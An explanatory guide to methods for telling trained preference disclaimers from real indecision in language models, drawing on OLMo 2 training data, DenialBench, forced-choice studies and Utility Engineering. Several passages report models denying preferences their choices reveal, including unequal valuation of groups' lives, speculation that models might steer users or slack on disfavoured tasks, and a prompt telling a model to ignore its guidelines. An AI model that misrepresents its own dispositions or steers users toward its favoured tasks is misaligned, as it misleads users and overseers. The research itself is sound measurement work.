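# How to Tell Trained Preference Disclaimers from Real Indecision in Language Models

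## What a model may mean when it says it has no preference

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that continue text, with extra training in how to hold a conversation. When users ask chatbots what they like, or which of two jobs they would rather do, the chatbots sometimes reply that they have no preference, that they cannot have one, or that they will not give one. These replies are preference disclaimers. DeTure (*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, 2026) asked 115 models to pick a creative writing prompt purely for their own enjoyment and got a disclaimer in about one in nine conversations.

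Whether a disclaimer is accurate matters in practice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that favours some tasks might steer users towards them or work less hard on the others. Claims about the welfare of AI systems may also rest on what the systems prefer.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would rather write a poem or alphabetize a list of words, and it replies that, as an AI, it has no preferences. There are four possible explanations. The chatbot might pick the poem nearly every time it has to choose, in which case the reply is a trained habit that hides a stable ranking. It might value the two tasks equally (indifference). It might rank neither task above the other and yet not treat them as equal (incomparability). Or its choices might change with the wording of the question, the order of the options or random sampling, and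 follow no ranking (instability). The last three are forms of indecision, because the model has no settled choice to report.

### How training can teach a set reply

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the chatbot example, "poem" and "list" compete only if the answer reaches a point where either word could come next. Once an answer has opened with "As an AI", the most likely continuation may be the rest of the disclaimer, so the answer may never reach that point.

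The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. This produces a base model, which has not learned to treat a question as something to answer. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that it may well continue one question with several more.

Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training in token prediction on a much smaller set of sample dialogues where an assistant answers well. Next, human raters often compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the kind of answer the raters favoured more probable. This step is usually called preference optimisation, which refers to the raters' preferences, not the model's. The finished chat model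 writes as a particular character, or persona, which by default is a helpful assistant.

Šekrst traced where stock disclaimers enter training, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions and the post-training text. The phrase "I don't have personal opinions" appears 0.04 times per billion tokens in a web-scale collection similar to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 224 times per billion in the sample dialogues used for fine-tuning. For "as an AI language model", the figures are 0.28 and 2,664. Someone chose the contents of these dialogues, which total only 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining.

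To test the effect of these dialogues, Šekrst gave the models the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. The final base model put 96% on "access" and about 0.1% on "feelings", which is about what one would expect from ordinary writing. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 24% for "access", 25% for "feelings" and 30% for "opinions". The model has only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and outsiders cannot repeat the count for the leading commercial models because the companies do not release the training text. Still, the experiment shows that a few curated dialogues can teach a model a reply it did not learn from trillions of tokens of ordinary writing.

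The model also gives this reply to certain kinds of question, not whenever it writes about itself. When Šekrst asked the finished chat model to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. Anthropic, which develops Claude, regards human-like behaviour as the default in AI assistants, not something developers must work to add. If that is right, a model that plays down any likeness to people has probably learned to do so in response to questions.

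OpenAI gives one motive for teaching such replies in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and asks the assistant to support users' thinking without an agenda of its own. DeTure adds that developers worry about deceiving users and encouraging them to treat software as a person.

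This doesn't clearly apply to poems and lists. The Model Spec approves "I don't have any opinions on that" as an answer about affirmative action, but it asks for casual conversation on matters of personal taste and counts a flat denial of consciousness as a violation. A disclaimer about alphabetising may therefore be a side effect of training on more sensitive questions. Developers also disagree about whether such disclaimers are a good idea. Anthropic objected in a 2024 post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), that models pick up biases and opinions in training, so a model that disclaims them will seem more neutral than it is.

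Raters compare the words of two answers without checking either against what the model would choose, so training could produce the same disclaimer whether the model has a firm ranking or none. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) therefore does not treat a trained "As an AI, I cannot" as evidence that a model lacks the property in question. The same caution applies to a model that claims preferences. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) successfully used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers over others, to make models express feelings and intentions more readily.

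DeTure draws a stronger conclusion, that developers are training models to misrepresent themselves, and compares such a model to an employee whose employer has trained them to deny having opinions about their work. Nobody would infer from the denials that the employee has no opinions. But the comparison is persuasive because we already know that employees have opinions, and we don't yet know whether a given model has a settled preference between a poem and a list.

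### Choosing and feeling

In everyday speech, to prefer tea is partly to enjoy it more. Economists often use the word without any claim about inner sensation. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges cost no more. An economist records that the shopper prefers the first bundle, and may assign it a higher number to mark the order. Wang and colleagues apply this usage to language models. They treat a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

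The chatbot's disclaimer may be accurate about its feelings but not about its choices. Suppose it feels nothing but picks the poem 95 times in 100. The disclaimer is then correct if the user was asking what the chatbot enjoys. It is wrong, and could mislead, if the user wanted to know what the chatbot tends to choose when it has a say in the work. Researchers' tests of disclaimers measure only choices. A thousand picks of the poem would not show that the chatbot enjoys poetry, and a failure to find any ranking would not show that it feels nothing.

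Discussions of trained denial often fail to distinguish denials of preference from denials of experience. DeTure's benchmark, for instance, combines both into a single score per model, although only a denial of preference can conflict with a record of choices.

A disposition to choose is also less than what most people mean by a desire. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that models consistently reported preferring some outcomes to others, but did no better work when better work would bring about the outcome they preferred. They did respond when simply urged to try harder. So even if the chatbot very consistently chooses the poem, we still don't know how much it would do to get it.

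### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions about tests that go beyond reading the reply. The table shows what each predicts for the poem and the list, assuming that any stable ranking favours the poem.

| Behind the reply | Repeat the question | Swap the order | Force a choice | Offer the real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained disclaimer over a stable ranking | The disclaimer again, with occasional slips towards the poem | The slips still favour the poem | The poem wins clearly, averaged over both orders | The model usually takes the poem and writes it |
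| Indifference | The disclaimer, or "either is fine" | No change, apart from position bias | An even split, averaged over both orders | An even split, which a slight improvement to either task would tip |
| Incomparability | The disclaimer, or a refusal to rank | No change, apart from position bias | An arbitrary pick, with no fixed split to expect | An arbitrary pick, which a slight improvement need not tip |
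| Instability | Answers that vary from run to run | The pick may switch tasks | The pick turns on wording, label or order | The pick may contradict the forced answer |

Repeating the question is the least useful test for telling the four cases apart. A model can give a trained disclaimer in any of them, so twenty identical replies may show only that the training was thorough.

Forcing a choice is more informative. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reason that a model which is indifferent between options A and B, and has no bias towards the first, should give each label exactly half of the probability. The condition about bias matters in practice, because Wang and colleagues found that several of their 20 models had a large position bias, which is a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label in the list. In their experiment on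 choosing questions to answer, they excluded six of the 20 models because each had a bias that would give one position at least a 76% chance of being chosen between otherwise equal options.

A hypothetical example shows why researchers have to vary the order of the options. If the chatbot picks the poem 90% of the time when the poem is listed first and 10% of the time when it is listed second, the average is 50%, and the apparent preference came entirely from the position. If the figures are 95% and 65%, the average is 80%. Position still affects the choice, but the chatbot usually picks the poem in either position. A researcher who only listed the poem first would see 90% in one case and 95% in the other, and could hardly tell the two cases apart.

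A model that picks each task half the time, averaged over both orders, may be defaulting to the first option because the two tasks are equal for it or because it has no way of ranking them. Kangyu Wang illustrates the second case with a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A traveller may find neither better without finding them equal. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher must improve one option slightly and check whether the choice changes. Instability is easier to detect when there are more than two tasks to compare. A model may pick the poem over the list, the list over a crossword and the crossword over the poem, which is inconsistent with any ranking. In the question experiment, Wang and colleagues found such cycles less often in more capable models, so instability is a more likely explanation for a weak model's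 disclaimer than for a strong one's.

Their experiments used real tasks similar to the poem and the list. The creative tasks included writing metaphors, the tedious ones included alphabetical sorting, and the models had to carry out whatever they chose. The models were usually more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious. This makes a preference for the poem plausible but doesn't establish it, because each trial offered a short and a long version of the same task, never a choice between sorting and writing metaphors.

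### Why one test is not enough

Every test of a disclaimer changes the conditions under which the model answers, which can heavily affect the answer. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 chat model "Are you conscious?" 25 times and got 23 denials. When told to answer in one word and not hedge, the model denied being conscious 15 times and asserted it 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it asserted that it was conscious 19 times in 25. The model was more likely giving the answer this last prompt seemed to call for than revealing the truth. A forced choice carries the same risk, since a model told to pick will pick even if it has no settled preference.

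In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflict. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. The comparisons in which a model still chose a value were more useful for predicting its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, a ranking built from comparisons in which it had to choose had a correlation of only about 0.2 with its forced choices in the dilemmas, where 1 would mean the same order. A ranking built from the choices it volunteered reached about 0.7.

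That looks like good evidence that a real ranking lies behind some of the neutral answers. But when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because so few decisive answers remained. A researcher who ran only the forced version would have reported a complete ranking for models that mostly decline to rank when given the option, while one who ran only the open version would have found almost no ranking in models whose voluntary choices do predict something.

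Other tests introduce other distortions. Researchers who read the probabilities of "poem" and "list" directly must do so at a point in the answer that the model might never have reached by itself. Starting the answer for the model commits it to words it might not have produced. A base model has not had the training that teaches the disclaimer, but it also lacks the assistant persona, and the two are hard to separate. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the chat model referred to itself as an AI in 5.2% of its continuations, down from 33.8%. A real choice of task introduces the length and difficulty of the work, which the original question left out.

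Running several tests helps because these distortions do not all bias the results in the same direction. If the chatbot leans towards the poem in a forced choice with the options in either order, in the probabilities, and in the work it takes on, the agreement is hard to explain by a single artefact. If the lean appears only in the forced choice, being made to choose may have produced it.

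## Recording when and how often the model disclaims

Before pressing a model to choose, a researcher needs to record what it does when it is free not to, by giving it the same comparisons in three formats. The first is free text, where the model can answer a question such as "Would you rather write a poem or alphabetize this list?" however it likes. The second ends the question with an instruction to reply A or B. The third adds neutral options, such as "equal" and "it depends".

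Each question needs many repetitions, because a single reply is little evidence of how often a model disclaims. Even if a model never disclaims in 40 conversations, its true rate could be as high as 7%. The repetitions should use several wordings and both orders of the options, and each should start a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answer often gives later answers consistent with it, as Gu, Wang and Han warn in *Alignment Revisited* (2025). Some researchers set the software to pick the most probable token every time. Identical questions then get nearly identical answers, so only a change of wording or order adds information.

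Giving a model two options doesn't guarantee that it will choose one. Gu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet general questions of principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and told it to pick one of two answers. It stayed neutral about 84% of the time, but it did choose when the same principles came up in concrete scenarios. Gu and colleagues suspect that its training taught it to avoid criticism by not committing to principles, but they did not test this. The scenarios also included details that the general questions left out, and those details may have been enough for the model to choose.

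Researchers who only want a ranking often discard disclaimers. The otherwise careful procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) labels the options with random letters, uses several wordings, and asks in both orders, but it discards any reply that names neither option. Suppose a chatbot disclaims 90 times in 100, picks the poem nine times, and picks the list once. After the discards, it shows the same 90% preference for the poem as a chatbot that picked the poem 90 times and the list 10 times. A study of disclaimers has to keep those 90 discarded replies and sort them.

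### Sorting the replies

Five labels cover most replies to the question about the poem and the list.

| Label | Example | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | "The poem." | Whether the model would choose it again |
| Equal | "I'd be equally happy with either." | Whether a small improvement to one task would decide it |
| It depends | "That depends on what the list is for." | Whether the model would choose once it knew |
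| Denial | "As an AI, I don't have preferences." | What the model would pick if it had to |
| Refusal | "I'd rather leave that to you." | The same, and why it won't answer |

Some replies need two labels. "I don't have preferences, but let's go with the poem" contains a denial and a choice, and a researcher who records only the denial loses the most useful part. The same applies when a model says it is picking at random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose randomly between two leisure activities for a user. The picks made by GPT, Gemini and some Claude models correlated with preferences the models had stated in separate conversations, although their replies mostly presented the picks as random.

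The easiest way to sort thousands of replies is to search for stock phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 replies that such a filter had flagged as refusals. Of these, 63 were refusals, and the other four were substantive answers with the phrase in the middle. All 54 replies that opened with a flagged phrase were refusals, so the phrase's position in the reply is worth recording. Checking flagged replies can't show how many disclaimers in unusual wording the filter missed, so someone also has to read a sample of the replies it didn't flag.

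The usual alternative is to use another language model as a judge to assign the labels. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals, shows how to check such a judge. Two people independently labelled the same 100 replies, settled their disagreements, and compared the result with the judge's labels. On the basic question of whether the model had complied, the judge matched their agreed labels 95% of the time. Its kappa was 0.857, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

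Judges do worse at telling whether a reply commits to an option, which is the distinction that matters most here. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had a person check two judges on 120 replies, many of them deliberately borderline. When the person and a judge both saw a commitment, they almost always agreed on its direction. But on whether the reply committed at all, the person agreed with one judge only 87.9% of the time and with the other only 78.3%. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), automated judges tended to merge the different kinds of abstention, and the study kept human labels instead.

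An average can hide large differences in how well a judge works across models. In the same study, a simple rule that sorted replies into agreement and disagreement had a kappa of 0.74 against human labels for US commercial models, but 0.25 for open-source ones. A researcher therefore needs to check the judge separately for each model, or at least each family. Using two judges helps if a person then reads the replies they classify differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) left such replies out, which did little harm because the results held under either judge alone. In a study of disclaimers, though, those replies are likely to be the half-disclaimers that most need reading.

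### Denying a preference and then choosing

DeTure's question about a creative writing prompt is the first of three turns in DenialBench, a benchmark of 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 per model. In the second turn, the model writes a response to the prompt it chose. In the third, it describes the "texture or quality" of its thinking while it wrote and rates the experience on 16 scales, such as cool to warm and automatic to intentional.

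Models denied having preferences in the first turn of 523 conversations (11.4%) and gave a denial in the final survey in 825 (18.0%). Only 298 conversations contained both. Some models answered the first question readily and then nearly always gave a denial in the survey. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% to 85%, and Kimi-K2.5's rose from 2.5% to 100%. The survey is about experience, so this change is not a contradiction, and only the 11.4% figure is relevant to preferences.

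The rates also depend heavily on the question. DeTure found almost no denial in Meta's Llama models in either turn. But *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* put roughly 130 questions about subjective experience to models from three families, including Llama, and found that they consistently denied being sentient.

DeTure argues that a model shows a preference when it says it has none and then chooses a prompt, but the protocol can't establish this. The model is asked for a prompt, so it will produce one if it is compliant, and there is no record of any alternative it rejected. Of 469 prompts that DeTure checked from conversations with an initial denial, 22.2% were artifacts of the extraction software and not choices by the model.

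DeTure also used a language model to analyse 100 prompts from conversations that began with a denial. The analysis listed recurring themes such as thresholds, archives and impossible cities. But the sample pools many models, so it doesn't show that any one model repeats a theme. Language models might also produce these themes whenever someone asks for an imaginative prompt. One control would be to request a prompt without mentioning enjoyment and see whether the themes change. Another would be to offer a model its own prompt alongside a plain one, many times and in both orders. If it reliably chose its own, that would be evidence of a preference.

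DenialBench assumes that training produces the denials. Its best evidence is that denial rates cluster by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials in 82% to 95% of conversations in both turns, while Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost none. Separate support comes from Šekrst, who found the stock phrases in the fine-tuning dialogues for the OLMo 2 family, which had rates of 82% to 87%. But models from one developer share much besides their training in how to talk about themselves, and DenialBench doesn't compare the same model before and after post-training. Even if training explains every denial, some could be true.

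### What a neutral option changes

Unlike a model that denies having preferences, a model that answers "equal" or "it depends" accepts the question but doesn't choose, so these answers look more like reports of indecision. Mahajan and colleagues collected such answers by asking models which of two values should take priority in a conflict. They covered every pair of 16 values, in both orders and in five wordings. Models could favour either value, weight the two equally, or answer that it depends or that they could not decide.

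Every model gave neutral answers about half the time or more, but the models favoured different ones. Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" in about 70% of cases, and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "depends". These answers should be recorded separately, because "depends" can accurately describe settled preferences that vary with the situation. A model might rank privacy above truthfulness for medical records and below it in court. But the same option also covered "cannot decide", so choosing it doesn't show whether a model has a conditional ranking or none. Asking again with the situation specified would show which.

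Models can also choose a neutral option simply because it is offered. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) could measure this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* because their questions had correct answers. They gave models an incomplete description of someone's preferences and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. In free text, the models often gave a definite answer that the description didn't support. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognizing when the description was insufficient, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option when the description was sufficient.

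The choice between the poem and the list has no known correct answer, so this kind of pull would look like indecision. Including some comparisons with an obvious answer, such as helping a user or insulting one, would reveal it. A model that says "it depends" even there is probably responding to the presence of that option. The order of the answers matters too. Mahajan and colleagues always put the neutral answers last, where a position bias could raise or lower their share. Rotating the order would remove that doubt.

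Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the values twice for each model, once from these abstract comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, leaving neutral answers out of both rankings. Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons, but not in the dilemmas, raised the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Under the same protocol, the two rankings tended to match better in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). This relationship did not appear when models had to choose a side in both the comparisons and the dilemmas.

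They conclude that neutral answers mark weak or indeterminate preferences, which a forced choice hides. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 gives this some support, because if the neutral answers had fallen on pairs at random, there would be no obvious reason for the remaining choices to predict the dilemmas so much better.

But a hedge learned in training could produce the same answers. Training might make "it depends" the standard reply whenever two respectable values conflict, whatever the model does in a real case. It might also distort the model's answers when it is forced to answer abstract questions, which would make those answers poor predictors even if its behaviour in the dilemmas were quite regular. At the extreme, a model that answers everything neutrally leaves no choices to rank, so its record is the same whether it is following a blanket policy or is completely undecided.

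### Forcing a choice on the pairs the model left open

A direct check is to ask again, with only two options, about just the pairs that a model answered with "equal" or "it depends". If the chatbot called the poem and the list equal but picks the poem 90% of the time, averaged over both orders, it had a preference that its neutral answer didn't show. If it picks each about half the time, indecision becomes more likely. Mahajan and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same 16 values, but they compared whole rankings, which can't show what the models chose on the pairs they had left undecided.

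The closest test to this one comes from research on social bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions with two options and then with a third, "Prefer not to answer". One set of questions was about which of two people, who differed only in a characteristic such as gender, should receive a benefit. On the gender questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose the third option 91.9% of the time and Qwen3 30B 96.9% of the time. With only two options, Llama favoured one gender by 77.4 percentage points, roughly an 89 to 11 split, while Qwen's gap was 3.6 points.

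Since both models declined nearly every question when they could, most of the forced choices must be on questions they would otherwise have left open. The models gave neutral answers at almost the same rate, but when forced to choose, one leaned strongly and Qwen hardly leaned at all on average. Qwen's small gap doesn't prove indecision, because firm leans in opposite directions on different questions would cancel out. Developers also have an obvious reason to teach neutrality on these questions, so the result may not carry over to poems and lists.

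Llama's lean also depended on the prompt format. The 77.4-point gap came from prompts that told the model to reason step by step. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked for an immediate answer instead, the gap was 24 points, so a forced choice can enlarge a lean as well as expose it.

The few choices a model makes while the neutral option is available are a poor substitute for the second round of questions, because the scoring method counts a question with only neutral answers as an exact tie. When a model declines nine times in ten, many questions will be ties, and they pull the average towards zero whatever the model would have picked. Llama's gap shrank from 77.4 points to 32.6 with the neutral option, but that doesn't necessarily mean its lean weakened.

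When a model leans towards one option in the pairs left open, the cause could also be something irrelevant in the prompt. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play users described as having no colour preference and choose between, for example, a tangerine phone case and a grey one. The models could accurately report that the user had no preference. Yet when the researchers changed the user's attitude to risk, or another trait unrelated to the choice, the choices shifted noticeably in 37.7% to 76.3% of the test cases, depending on the model. The models were playing a character, so these results are weak evidence about their own preferences, but an irrelevant detail in a prompt, such as the user being in a hurry, could shift a model's own choices in the same way.

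One control is to change the irrelevant details and see whether the lean persists. Another is to include placebo pairs, where there is no reason to prefer either task, such as alphabetizing one of two lists of equally ordinary words. If the chatbot's lean is as strong in the placebo pairs as it is between the poem and the list, the method is producing the lean.

### Which comparisons draw the disclaimer

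The pattern of disclaimers across comparisons may be more informative than the overall rate. A blanket policy should produce disclaimers about equally often whatever the options are, while indecision should produce them most often when the options are close. A model that can't decide between writing a poem and writing a short story should still choose easily between writing a poem and alphabetizing ten thousand lines. None of the studies above tested this prediction.

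To test it, a researcher needs a measure of closeness that doesn't come from the disclaimers, such as how often each option wins against other options when the model has to choose. Options can be close without being trivial. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a theoretical account of human indecision, separates indifference from conflict, where a decision carries great moral weight and has no clear answer. Disclaimers might therefore cluster around the hardest comparisons as well as the most trivial.

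Developers have most reason to teach neutrality on contested subjects, and those may also be the subjects on which a model's choices are most evenly balanced. If so, disclaimers trained for those subjects would correlate with close choices almost as well as disclaimers from real indecision would. The comparisons should therefore include harmless pairs that are close, such as two similar poems, where disclaimers would point to indecision. They should also include sensitive pairs that are lopsided, such as a mild political joke against a vicious one, where disclaimers would point to training. The 16 values that Mahajan and colleagues used can't separate the two explanations, because developers endorse all of them and few pairs have an obvious winner.

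## Forcing a choice and checking the answers for consistency

When a model disclaims preferences or answers "it depends", a researcher has nothing to rank. Forcing the model to choose between two options produces an answer, but one answer shows very little, because the model has to pick even if it has no reason to favor either option. Hundreds of forced choices between overlapping pairs of options can show whether the picks fit together into a ranking.

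### Collecting the answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the chatbot that disclaims a preference between the poem and the list has a ranking of ten tasks. The ten tasks make 45 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders and five wordings, with each version asked ten times, takes 4,500 questions, each in a new conversation. This is practical because each answer is a single letter.

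Repeating a comparison is no substitute for swapping the order of its options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a system called JEV on comparisons from political science. When given the same 493 comparisons a second time, JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. But swapping the two options changed the winner in almost 9% of comparisons.

Changing only the order of the options doesn't show whether a bias comes from an option's position or its label. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question with four empty options, and most of the models favoured C. The paper attributes this to the label, although C was also third in the list. A researcher can separate the two by swapping the letters without moving the options, so that the top task is sometimes labelled B.

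Even a forced choice produces some refusals, and researchers should keep them in the data. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 dilemmas to nine models and asked for a single letter. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of the time, sometimes explaining that one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. The refusals disappeared under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) typical of those for AI agents. A study that used only this system prompt would have found no sign of reluctance.

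The wording needs to vary because small changes can turn the question into a different one. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" When one paraphrase asked which name the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet, which is a sensible answer to a question about sorting. Paraphrases phrased as commands also seemed to increase the bias toward the first option. It therefore helps to look at the results for each wording before pooling them.

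The last step is to include placebo pairs, in which both options are identical. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* paired each of 170 investment portfolios with itself and scored how evenly a model divided its choices between the labels A and B. An even split scored 1, and always choosing the same label scored 0. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which means that they chose one label at least 95% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836, or roughly a 58 to 42 split.

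A model can show a strong bias on placebo pairs and still respond to the content of other pairs. The same study found that, after correcting for position, all 12 models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk every time.

Swapping two identical options produces exactly the same prompt, so identical options can be used to measure position bias but not any false preference that remains after correcting for it. To measure the remaining preference, the researcher needs options that differ in their text but should be equally good, like the two lists of ordinary words.

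### Separating a ranking from position bias

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each option a number, its utility, and assumes that the bigger the gap between two utilities, the more often the better option wins. With a term for position, the model is:

logit P(X chosen) = (u_X − u_Y) + αs

P(X chosen) is the probability that the model picks X over Y. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0 and 92% (odds of 11.5 to 1) becomes 2.44. The utilities of the two options are u_X and u_Y. The value of s is +1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes second. The strength of the position bias is α, which is positive if the bias favours the first option and negative if it favours the second.

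For a single pair, half the sum of the two logits is the utility gap, because the position terms cancel, and half their difference is α. The table applies this to two invented chatbots, with the poem as X and the list as Y.

| | Poem chosen when first | Poem chosen when second | Utility gap | α | Poem's share without position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a preference | 92% (logit 2.44) | 84% (logit 1.66) | 2.05 | 0.39 | 89% |
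| Chatbot with position bias | 95% (logit 2.94) | 6% (logit −2.75) | 0.10 | 2.85 | 52% |

With 100 answers in each order, the standard error of the biased chatbot's utility gap would be about 0.31, so a gap of 0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. The other chatbot's gap of 2.05 would have a standard error of about 0.23, so it is far too large to be explained by chance.

An α of 2.85 is large but realistic. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between two people's names, and fitting a similar equation showed that they were between 2.49 and 22.08 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. If these are ratios of odds, they correspond to an α from about 0.9 to 3.1. Order influenced the choice more than the gender, age, popularity or race associated with the names did.

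Averaging the percentages is simpler than fitting the equation and gives nearly the same answer for these two chatbots, but it can badly understate a preference when position bias is strong. If a chatbot picks the poem 99% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 64.5%, which looks like a mild lean. The equation gives a utility gap of 1.87, which corresponds to picking the poem 87% of the time without position bias.

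This correction works well only if position adds about the same amount to every comparison. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the options changed the winner about equally often in two sets of questions. JEV favoured the second option in one set but had almost no overall lean in the other, so the changes in that set must have gone in both directions. A single α would not capture position effects that differ in direction between questions. With enough data, a researcher can fit a separate α for each wording or type of question.

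### Cycles and unseen pairs

The equation always fits a single pair perfectly, because it has two unknowns and only two percentages to fit. It can fail only with more pairs. Ten tasks have ten utilities, but only the gaps between them matter, so the researcher can set one to zero. The other nine and α then have to fit 90 percentages, one for each pair in each order.

One sign of failure is a preference cycle (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X), because u_X would have to be greater than itself. If a model chose between every pair at random, a quarter of groups of three options would form cycles.

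A few cycles are compatible with a real ranking. If the model likes three tasks almost equally, sampling noise alone can produce a cycle. A cycle counts against a ranking only if all three wins are clear after correcting for the order of the options.

Position bias can also create cycles or hide them, depending on how the researcher lists the options. Suppose a chatbot always picks the first option. If the three questions are "poem or list", "list or crossword", and "crossword or poem", its answers form a cycle. If the last question is "poem or crossword" instead, they form a ranking, with the poem at the top and the crossword at the bottom. Asking every question in both orders shows that the chatbot's answers depend on position and reflect neither a cycle nor a ranking.

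A stricter check is to predict choices that were not used to fit the ranking. The researcher sets aside perhaps a fifth of the pairs, fits the utilities to the rest, and counts how often the model chooses the option with the higher utility in the pairs set aside. Both orders of a pair must go into the same group, because otherwise the data used for fitting would already partly contain the answer being predicted. Setting aside one wording as well would show whether the ranking still predicts choices when the question is phrased differently.

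### Forced choices in large models

The best-known study of this kind is the Center for AI Safety's *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

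The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, which was too many to test. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs and fitted provisional utilities. They then concentrated on pairs where the utilities were close or the events had appeared in few comparisons. This took 8,965 pairs per model, with ten answers for each order of the two events. They tested the final utilities on other pairs, chosen at random.

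A Thurstonian model, closely related to Bradley–Terry, treats each option's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with its own average and spread. The probability of choosing X over Y is the probability that X's draw is higher. Choices involving an option with a wide spread are less predictable, an effect the basic Bradley–Terry model can't represent.

The ranking for GPT-4o correctly predicted 92.0% of choices in the test pairs, compared with 50.3% when Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same statistical model to an artificial chooser that answered at random. Across the language models, this accuracy had a correlation of about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Cycles became rarer as models grew and fell below 1% in the largest. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistently picked the same option when the order of the options was switched or the question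 was repeated.

These strong results rule out the idea that large models answer such questions at random. But many of the comparisons were probably easy. The events included an asteroid devastating the Earth and the model receiving a ceramic coffee mug, and a model can rank those with only a general idea of what people consider good news. High accuracy over 500 such events doesn't guarantee a settled choice between two harmless tasks. The models are also old, although there is no obvious reason to expect newer ones to be less consistent.

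Mazeika and colleagues report that models deny valuing one group's lives above another's when asked outright, but their forced choices imply that they do. The researchers varied the number of people each option would save and calculated an exchange rate between the groups. If the forced choices are a good guide, the models have a ranking that they deny and that most people would find objectionable.

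### Whether "always A" means indifference

Even the large models sometimes picked the same letter when the options were swapped. When they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it can't say so. A person forced to choose between two equally good options might also tick the first box every time.

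In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice depended on the content again. They also found that averaging the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, considerably improved the fitted rankings' predictions on test pairs for a wide range of models.

The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging removes position bias whatever its cause. The rankings should improve even if the bias is just a fault in how the model handles lists. The car example is more persuasive, because it shows that GPT-4o was taking the options into account. Still, the range from $1,000 to $10,000 is wide, and GPT-4o might have had a preference at $3,000 that was too weak to overcome the bias.

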